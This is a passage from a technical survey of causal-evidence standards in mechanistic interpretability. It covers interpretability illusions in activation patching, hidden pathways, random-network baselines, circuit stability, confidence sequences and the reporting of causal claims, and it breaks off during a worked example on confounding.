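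Another response is to require more interventions. This works for the addition examples, and it settled the meaning of the neuron in the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and show that every component it leaves out has no effect. A circuit with only $a$ would fail, because $b$ has an effect once $a$ is removed.

However, adding more interventions of the same type doesn't fix the problem with non-linear maps, because the theorem covers every intervention that uses values from real inputs, including those that change several variables together. Fewer explanations also pass stricter tests. As Redwood Research made its account of the parentheses model more specific, the account preserved less of the model's performance, even though the model was tiny and the task simple.

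If several explanations pass, researchers can also accept them all and report what they have in common. In all 12 placements for the second XOR network, the same neuron represents "both", but which of two other neurons represents "at least one" varies. The claim that this neuron represents "both" is therefore well supported, at least among the formulas tested, even though the full algorithm isn't identified.

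This seems like the best response when the family is small enough to list. In a large network, researchers can find only some members, for example by repeating the search from different starting points, and the ones they miss may not share what the others have in common. The family can also be too broad to be informative. If the maps are unrestricted, it includes every algorithm that solves the task, and these may have nothing in common except their answers.

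Méloux and colleagues say a unique explanation may be unattainable. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The comparison fits the XOR formulas that differ only in wording, but not circuits in different parts of a network, because removing one is a different experiment from removing the other.

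The pragmatic reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps predict or control the model. In a later review of the causal scrubbing post, one of its authors went further, saying that researchers who use a model's internals should measure their success on practical tasks. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and wrote that the method's negative results had helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability.

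This standard is not easy to meet. In *Would This Change Your Answer*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study shows that access to a model's internals can fail to improve predictions about cause and effect. The tools didn't test algorithms, however, so the study doesn't show that a tested algorithm would be equally unhelpful.

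The value of a practical test also depends on how closely it matches the intended use. In the network that stores its sum twice, the circuit with $a$ predicts every ordinary output correctly, so it would pass a test of prediction. But someone who relied on it to stop the network from adding $i$ and $j$ would fail, because removing $a$ leaves the other copy of the sum in place.

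## Checking that an intervention works through the model's normal computation

An intervention can change a model's output exactly as a hypothesis predicts and still be poor evidence about how the model works. The edited activation may be a vector that no ordinary input would produce, and the later layers may then reach the expected answer through a computation they never otherwise perform. The edit caused the new answer, but this doesn't show that the model normally gets its answer this way.

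### Two useless directions that work together

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that copies its input, $x$, to its output. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The unit $h_1$ tracks $x$ perfectly, but the output does not depend on it. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

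Suppose we patch from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1. Patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching $h_1$ alone does nothing because its output weight is zero, and patching $h_2$ alone does nothing because it is 0 on both inputs. But we can also patch along the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0):

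$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 0 + 4 + 1 = 5$$

The output is again exactly 5. The difference between the inputs comes from $h_1$, and the patch moves half of it into $h_2$, which then affects the output for the first time. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the result suggests that $v$ carries $x$, even though the network actually uses $h_3$.

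Feed-forward layers are likely to contain such directions. In GPT-2 small, each one has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix converts their values to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues expect an illusory direction in most feed-forward layers between two components that exchange information about a concept.

They tested this on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send their signal to the name movers in layers 9 and 10, and the feed-forward layer in between had no known role. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction that makes swaps succeed, found one there anyway. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference between the two names, where 100% brings it to zero:

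| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next matrix's output eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, the effect changed little when the patch left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect where the name movers attend, or when it covered the whole stream. The residual stream is a safer place to patch because everything that earlier components add at that position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

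Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so memorised examples don't explain the result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, even though a random layer has not learned to do anything with the names.

They also found that a popular method for editing facts, which changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, is roughly equivalent to an edit along one direction. That equivalent edit stopped working when they removed the part of the direction that the model ignores. This may explain why other researchers were able to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

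### The reply from the developers of alignment search

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common. They object to calling it an illusion because they see no reason why natural variation in a layer should exclude directions that have no effect on the next layer.

They also show that the test can reject a correct direction. In the copying network, the direction of $h_3$ is (0, 0, 1), and the part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 using only that part, the output rises from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change. The same calculation for the illusory direction gives 40%, so the wrong direction scores higher on the test.

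This result holds only if the remaining part is not rescaled to unit length. The usual definition of a patch requires rescaling, and both directions then give the full 5, because only one direction in this tiny network affects the output. Either way, the test does not single out $h_3$. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction take the role of $h_3$. The distinction is easier to defend in a transformer, where a similar rotation would have to mix different components.

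Wu and colleagues also think there is little evidence of illusions in real models. The feed-forward direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so moving the logit difference almost halfway to zero is a large effect for one layer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only implement "return the other prompt's answer", and this criticism is hard to dispute.

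For the name task, both sides would reject the feed-forward direction, though for different reasons. Their disagreement matters more if a direction can score well without working through the model's normal computation.

### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2026) proves that swapping coordinates between natural activations must sometimes create unnatural ones. For example, if the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. The same problem arises for every convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where any combination of coordinates can occur naturally.

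Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. With all three, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. The comparison covers whole distributions, so it doesn't measure what share of individual edits left the natural range.

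Moving an activation outside its natural range is often harmless. If the next matrix is $W$ and an edit adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and nothing later changes. An unusually large value is also harmless if the later layers use only its sign. Whether an edit is harmful depends on the claim, because an edit that would mislead someone about the model's normal mechanism may be fine for someone who only wants to control its output.

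The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an edit. They give an example with three units, whose sum is positive for class A and zero for class B:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Each class has two natural activations. The edit adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations for class B:

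| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, but one works through $u_1$, which the network also uses to answer A on natural inputs, while the other works entirely through $u_3$, which is never active on natural inputs. The edits cannot be distinguished by their outputs alone, and the same edit can take a normal route on one input and a hidden one on another.

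An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the edited activation gives A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the intended variable values and penalise the edited activation for its distance from that average. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. On artificial data, a modified version reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases, and the learned directions worked better on new classes. The penalty requires natural examples with the right combination of values, and they had to generate these for the language model. They also warn that bringing an edited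 activation closer to natural ones doesn't guarantee that the edit avoids hidden pathways.

### Planting hidden pathways to test the checks

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions took the wrong route, so it is hard to tell whether a check works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. A planted unit computes

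$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later feed-forward layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any of their test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. An edit that pushes $u \cdot x$ above $b$ switches the unit on, and the unit then pushes the model towards some answer.

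They ran 1,405,500 interventions on two main tasks: choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but the answer flipped when they switched off the planted units.

The planted pathways took four forms:

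- new units that are normally silent
- extra input to one existing neuron
- extra input to 64 existing neurons
- extra input to 128 existing neurons, with each neuron's value kept within its normal range, so that only the combination is unusual.

One obvious check is how far the edited activation is from its nearest natural neighbours. The other main check, which Liu and Chen developed, looks at the later layers instead. For each later feed-forward neuron at the final position, they record its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range. If $D$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $D_{\text{clamped}}$ is the difference with clamping, the score is

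$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median } |D(x)| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. Suppose an edit gives a logit difference of 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and the typical difference is 3. The score is then $(4 - 1)/3 = 1$, which means clamping lowered the logit difference by as much as the typical difference.

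The next table shows how well each check separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The numbers are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, and each range covers all four models:

| Check | Type of hidden pathway | Gender task | Verb task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | All four | 0.21–0.46 | 0.20–0.62 |
| Clamping | Takes single neurons out of range | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 |
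| Clamping | Unusual combination only | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | Unusual combination only | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so distance was misleading. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small edits change the model's decision, while genuine successes often needed larger edits. This may partly reflect how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways. A weaker natural pathway might need a larger edit, which would make distance more informative.

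A different measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, and it did better in some cases but was inconsistent. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models (which score a language model's answers), uses this distance to flag unusual patches. It labels a flagged patch harmful if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores. This rule would miss patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism but stay close to natural activations. It would also label a patch harmful if an unusual activation produced a large effect through the normal mechanism.

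Clamping worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but this is partly by design. Clamping new units that are always silent is almost the same as switching them off, and Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success by switching those units off.

The pathways that kept every neuron in range are a fairer test. Clamping did much worse on them, except with GPT-2 on the verb task. In most cases, clamping did better when each layer's activation was first projected onto patterns found in similar natural activations. For Qwen on the gender task, however, no check was reliably better than chance.

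### High accuracy through the wrong route

Results from the planted models also resolve the question left open by the dispute over illusions. A direction can score very well even when nearly all of its successes depend mainly on the wrong pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on GPT-2 with pathways that push neurons out of range, it succeeded on 87–91% of the gender examples, but 90–95% of those successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. Across all four models, that share was 81–100%.

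DAS didn't always work mainly through the planted route. For verbs in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, only 0.2–7% of successes depended mainly on that route, compared with 47–76% in Qwen.

Penalising unusual activity in the later layers helped on GPT-2. On the gender task, it cut the share of successes that depended on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty didn't fix a restricted version of DAS that could not use the main directions carrying the model's own signal. This version succeeded less often with the penalty, and at least 92% of its remaining successes on the gender task still relied on the planted pathways.

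### What happens in unmodified models

Planting pathways shows which checks work when a hidden pathway exists, but not how common such pathways are in ordinary models, so Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the four models without planting anything. For whole-activation patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions scored above 1.

Restricted DAS in Qwen was the exception. When Liu and Chen excluded one principal component (a direction along which activations vary most) and the direction that ordinary DAS had found, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task scored above 1. All 49 edited the activation at the final token and moved it much further from natural activations than whole patches did. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no known answer to check them against, and because later layers may compensate for the clamping in ways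 that distort the score.

The same kind of search in Pythia-6.9B succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes scored above 1. Finding a second direction that works therefore does not prove that there is a hidden pathway, because the model's own signal may extend beyond the few directions the researchers excluded.

The low rates are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. In the planted models, a score above 1 caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was unusual. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final position, so it can miss routes through attention or other positions. Natural pathways of these kinds could be common without affecting the results.

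### Which checks to run, and in what order

We start with the checks that need the fewest new tools. Suppose we swap in a direction's value from a singular sentence and the verb changes from "are" to "is".

1. **Decide what the claim is.** The remaining checks are for the claim that the model normally uses this direction to choose the verb, not for claims about control alone.
2. **Test new nouns, templates and contexts, in both directions.** This can expose a direction that only fits the training pairs, or an edit with side effects in some contexts. It can miss a hidden pathway that works on every input, as the illusory direction for names did on new sentences.
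3. **Patch the whole component.** If one direction has a large effect but the whole activation has almost none, the direction may be illusory. The component could also contain two real signals that normally cancel, so this is a reason to investigate and not a verdict. Agreement between the two patches doesn't rule out a hidden pathway either.
4. **Remove the part that the next matrix ignores.** This is straightforward for the neurons of a feed-forward layer. Rescale what remains to unit length, and report the effect before and after. A large drop is a warning sign, but the copying network shows that the test can fail to separate a good direction from a bad one. In the residual stream, later components between them may read every direction, so the researcher has to choose which ones count.
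5. **Measure the distance from natural activations.** Compare it with the distances between natural activations, and report it even if it is small. A large distance is a reason to try a smaller edit, especially since interactions with the rest of the network tend to grow with the size of the change. A small distance is not evidence that the edit used the normal route.
6. **Clamp the later neurons to their normal ranges.** If the verb changes back, the edit probably relied on unusual activity, although compensation by later layers can exaggerate this. Repeat the test with projection to look for unusual combinations. Estimate the ranges on separate prompts, which is stricter than Liu and Chen's use of the same prompts for both purposes.
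7. **Plant some pathways and repeat the checks.** This shows whether the tests could have detected a problem in this model and on this task. Liu and Chen's main runs took 2 to 12 minutes per configuration, so it need not be expensive. The planted pathways should include some that keep every neuron in range, but a natural pathway may still differ from all of them.

If a learned direction fails, researchers can retrain it with a penalty on unusual activity in the later layers, then repeat the checks on new data. These checks should include a clamping test that the retraining didn't directly optimise for, because training can reduce the penalised quantity without removing the hidden pathway.

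## Testing a result against chance and stating its assumptions

An analysis can find a mechanism where none exists. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared, by chance, to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

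Researchers can test a result against chance by running the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism and seeing whether the real network gives a clearly stronger result.

### Choosing a comparison

Several comparisons are possible, and they answer different questions:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Embeddings kept, later layers random | Does it depend on anything the later layers learned? |
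| One layer re-initialised | Does it depend on what this layer learned? |
| Labels shuffled | Could the method get this score by fitting noise? |
| An early checkpoint | Did the structure appear or grow later in training? |

Only a network with fully random weights is certain to lack a learned mechanism. An early checkpoint may already have learned part of the mechanism, and re-initialising one layer leaves the others trained. Shuffling the labels leaves the whole network trained, so it tests the method rather than the network. If a probe performs better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, the activations are related to the labels, but the same relationship might exist in a random network.

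### Computing a p-value

The researcher first needs a test statistic, $T$, which is one number for how well the explanation fits. For a probe, this could be accuracy on held-out data. For attributions, it could be their correlation with the measured effects of replacing each token. The researcher then applies the whole method to $B$ random networks and counts how many score at least as high as the real one:

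$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same set as the random networks, so the formula adds 1 to both the number of random networks that score at least as high and the total number of random networks. Suppose a probe scores 74% on the trained network, and one of 20 random networks reaches 75% while the rest score below 74%. Then $p = 2/21$, or about 0.095. If none had reached 74%, $p$ would be $1/21$, or about 0.048, the smallest value possible with 20 random networks.

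That limit becomes a problem when one tests many layers. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 layers each test needs a $p$ below about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks. Fewer are needed if the test statistic is the best layer's score, for the real network and for every random one. Each random network then has the same opportunity to produce a high-scoring layer by chance, so no further correction is needed.

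### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* passed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then tested whether the principal components of each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. Simple probes trained on the layers also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

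Running many tests can be expected to produce correlations like these by chance. Among 200 tests of pure noise, about 10 will have a p-value below 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests. They expect that these weak correlations would not remain significant after a correction, but they don't report running one.

The probe result probably isn't luck, so correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove it. Even a BERT with random weights gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence still contains information about which words are in it. A probe can learn from this that sentences with "terrible" tend to be negative. That information comes from the input, not from any useful processing by BERT. Comparing the probe with one trained on a random network can reveal this, unlike comparing it with random guessing.

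The researchers made that comparison in a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers, so a larger sample or a better probe might find a difference. BERT may still encode sentiment, but these probes don't show what training added.

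Trained networks passed the test in two other experiments. For parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a baseline that always predicts the most common label. But with 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, which wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers.

The other experiment used the language model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this share to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was far above the random ones. The model therefore seems to build up information about location, but much of what a probe finds was already in the embeddings.

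### The same test for other methods

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model, can still look plausible after the model's weights are replaced with random ones. A map that mostly follows the outlines of objects will look sensible whatever the model has learned. Explanations of models trained on text or DNA also need more than a reasonable appearance to show that they reflect what the model has learned.

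Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce features that appear interpretable. Joshi and colleagues add that automated scores for feature descriptions can be high even on random structure. One likely reason is that language is highly structured, and a random network still gives similar vectors to repeated uses of the same word. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, unless features from a random network score clearly lower.

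Tests based on interventions also need a comparison with a network that has random weights, since distributed alignment search can succeed even on such a network. For circuits, this comparison is often poor because a random network can't do the task and so has no behaviour for a circuit to preserve. Random circuits of the same size in the trained network are a more informative comparison.

### How much discovered circuits vary

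A result that beats a random network may still change when the analysis is repeated. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change when the data or settings change. They used attribution patching to score the connections between components, averaged the scores over a dataset, and kept the important connections. They studied the indirect-object, greater-than and verb-agreement tasks in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

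To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's:

| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples, resampled | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

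Resampling draws a dataset from the original examples with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. An overlap of 0.561 means two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14.

Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than collecting new data did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The paraphrasing results leave out verb agreement, which makes the rows harder to compare.

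Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each input, and its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 inputs reduces the uncertainty tenfold, so this variation is less of a problem for strong connections. Connections near the cut-off are the most likely to drop in and out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these borderline connections might explain some of the instability, and their overlap measure gives them the same weight as strong ones.

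The choice of settings can matter even more. On the greater-than task, one configuration found a circuit of 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama, and only 3 of them were in the median circuit, which had 28. The overlap was 0.086, and the difference in size meant it could have been at most 0.36. Both circuits gave different outputs from the model on about 20% of inputs, so circuit error gives no good reason to choose between them. The overlap fell as low as 0.071 on the indirect-object task, but all of those circuits were poor explanations, with outputs that differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs.

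Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They studied one family of methods on three simple tasks, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, although most other methods also average scores over a sample and then apply a cut-off. Resampling can show which connections appear nearly every time. Instability is expected if several circuits can do the same job, but it can also come from too little data or a poor approximation.

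### Checking results while the experiment runs

Researchers often check their results before an experiment has finished. They might check after 100 patches and again after 500, then stop once the result looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. Each additional check is another chance to miss, so the overall error rate is higher than 5%.

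*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces this interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. A researcher can therefore check the result as often as they like and stop sampling at any point.

The method estimates an average score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and each score has to lie between 0 and 1. For activation patching, the score is the share of the behaviour that the patch restores:

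$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $g$ is the logit difference in each run. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1.

The simplest confidence sequence divides the permitted error, $\delta = 0.05$, among all possible sample sizes. Each size $n$ gets $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to exactly $\delta$. The interval after $n$ runs is the average score plus or minus

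$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

After 2,000 runs, $b_n$ is about 0.070. The same formula with the whole 5% assigned to one planned sample size gives 0.030, so the freedom to stop at any time more than doubles the width.

Another version gives a smaller margin when the scores vary little. For each possible average $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The researcher rules out every $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this reduced the margin after 2,000 runs from about 0.070 to 0.005. This version needed 102 runs to establish that a circuit of 13 heads restores at least 90% of the behaviour, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

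Asiaee also tested the guarantee by checking results after every 10 samples and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Over 500 repetitions per setting, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed.

Searching through many components requires a further correction. With the simpler method, dividing the 5% error among GPT-2 small's 144 heads widens the margin after 2,000 runs only from 0.070 to 0.078, so there is rarely a good reason to omit the correction.

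The guarantee applies only to the stated inputs and interventions. In an experiment on handwritten digits, one compressed network matched the original 99% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

A precise estimate also doesn't identify the mechanism. A circuit of 3 heads restored 96.4% of the behaviour, compared with 97.2% for 13 heads, so a high certified score is poor evidence about which heads are necessary. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification. The effect of a patch can be measured very precisely even when the patch works through a hidden pathway.

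### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues compared the language of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. They assigned each method and each claim to one of Pearl's three levels of causation. "Correlates with" is an associational claim, "mediates" is interventional, and "encodes" or "the circuit" counts as counterfactual. Of the claims, 53.5% could be read as stronger than their evidence, with a 95% interval of 44% to 63%. Most of these were one level too high, typically because a paper used patching to find some important components and then called them "the circuit".

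The figure depends on who codes the claims and how they treat doubtful cases. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, coded the claims with human oversight, and seven models then repeated the coding independently. Their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models' agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the claim. Treating a dozen doubtful cases as acceptable wording lowers the main figure to 47%.

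The rules aren't entirely consistent either. Joshi and colleagues place "encodes" at the counterfactual level in their codebook, but their checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim. This supports their view that the field lacks a settled vocabulary, but it also means that many of the gaps may be disagreements about words. They caution that the audit measures how readers could interpret a claim, not whether the findings are wrong.

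Lin and Liu checked whether 10 papers stated the assumptions their causal claims need. None had a section on identification assumptions, though 6 discussed some of the assumptions elsewhere. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, though 3 reported a partial check. Half treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

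They also found no such section in a further 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The coders agreed 57% of the time on how far papers disclose their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a measure of fit in place of an argument about identification, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved.

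The two audits give good reason to think that readers often have to work out for themselves what a causal claim means and assumes, but neither shows how many published claims are false.

### A reporting template for one patching claim

Lin and Liu want papers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect, list the assumptions, test them where possible, and explain what follows if they fail. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues adds the estimand, the alternatives not yet ruled out, and the limits of the claim. The example below, which uses invented numbers, shows how a paper could report these items for one attention head in GPT-2 small and the choice between "are" and "is".

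| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Causal: the average effect of an intervention on the model |
| Estimand | Average change in the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" |
| Intervention | Replace the head's output at the last position with its output on the singular version of the sentence, and let later layers recompute |
| Inputs | 1,000 phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", with a plural subject and a singular second noun; sample size fixed in advance |
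| Choice of head | Largest effect among 144 heads on 200 other phrases |
| Result | −1.4 (95% interval −1.5 to −1.3) |
| Control | −0.1 when the replacement comes from a phrase with a different plural subject |

The researcher chose the head using separate phrases, so the result doesn't need a correction for the search over heads. An ordinary confidence interval is also fine because the researcher fixed the sample size before the experiment.

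The measured average requires few assumptions beyond a representative sample of phrases. Saying that the head carries information about grammatical number requires more:

| Assumption | Test that could refute it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The effect comes from the change in number | Patch from a different plural subject; a drop close to 1.4 counts against it | The head affects the verb, but perhaps not through number |
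| The patch works through the model's normal computation | Clamp later neurons to their normal ranges; losing most of the effect counts against it | The patch changes the verb, but may not reveal how the model normally chooses it |
| The patch does more than push the model towards "is" | Patch plural outputs into singular phrases; no rise in the logit difference counts against it | The patch favours "is" regardless of number |

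In this example, the control supports the first assumption, but the researcher would still have to run the other two tests. The researcher would also have to rule out substitutes before calling the head "the agreement mechanism".

If all three assumptions pass their tests, suitable wording would be: "In GPT-2 small, on 1,000 phrases with a plural subject and a singular second noun, replacing this head's output with its output on the same phrase with a singular subject lowers the logit difference between 'are' and 'is' by 1.4 on average. Our controls suggest that the head carries information about the subject's number and that this information affects the verb in these phrases. We have not tested whether other heads carry it too."

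## Moving from the model's mechanism to causes in the world

A claim can pass every check so far and still describe only the network. Whether the model's inputs represent causes of the events it predicts depends mostly on how the training data were generated.

### A treatment that looks deadly

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are severely ill. Doctors give oxygen to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. Oxygen helps both groups: it lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe patients and from 2% to 1% in mild ones. These are the expected numbers:

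| | With oxygen | Deaths | Without oxygen | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 180 | 72 | 20 | 10 |
| Mild | 80 | 0.8 | 720 | 14.4 |
| All | 260 | 72.8 (28.0%) | 740 | 24.4 (3.3%) |

A model without data on severity learns the bottom row. It predicts a 28.0% risk of death for patients with an oxygen code and 3.3% for the rest. Both predictions are accurate as long as doctors keep treating patients the same way. But giving oxygen to everyone instead of no one would lower the death rate from 11.6% to 8.8% (116 deaths to 88), even though the model's predicted risk rises by 24.7 percentage points when the code appears.

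The difference comes from how each calculation weights the two groups. Let $s$ be severity. The model's prediction uses the mix of patients who happened to get oxygen, 69% of whom were severe:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{oxygen}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{oxygen})\,P(\text{death} \mid \text{oxygen}, s) = 0.280$$

The effect of giving everyone oxygen uses the mix in the whole population, 20% of whom are severe:

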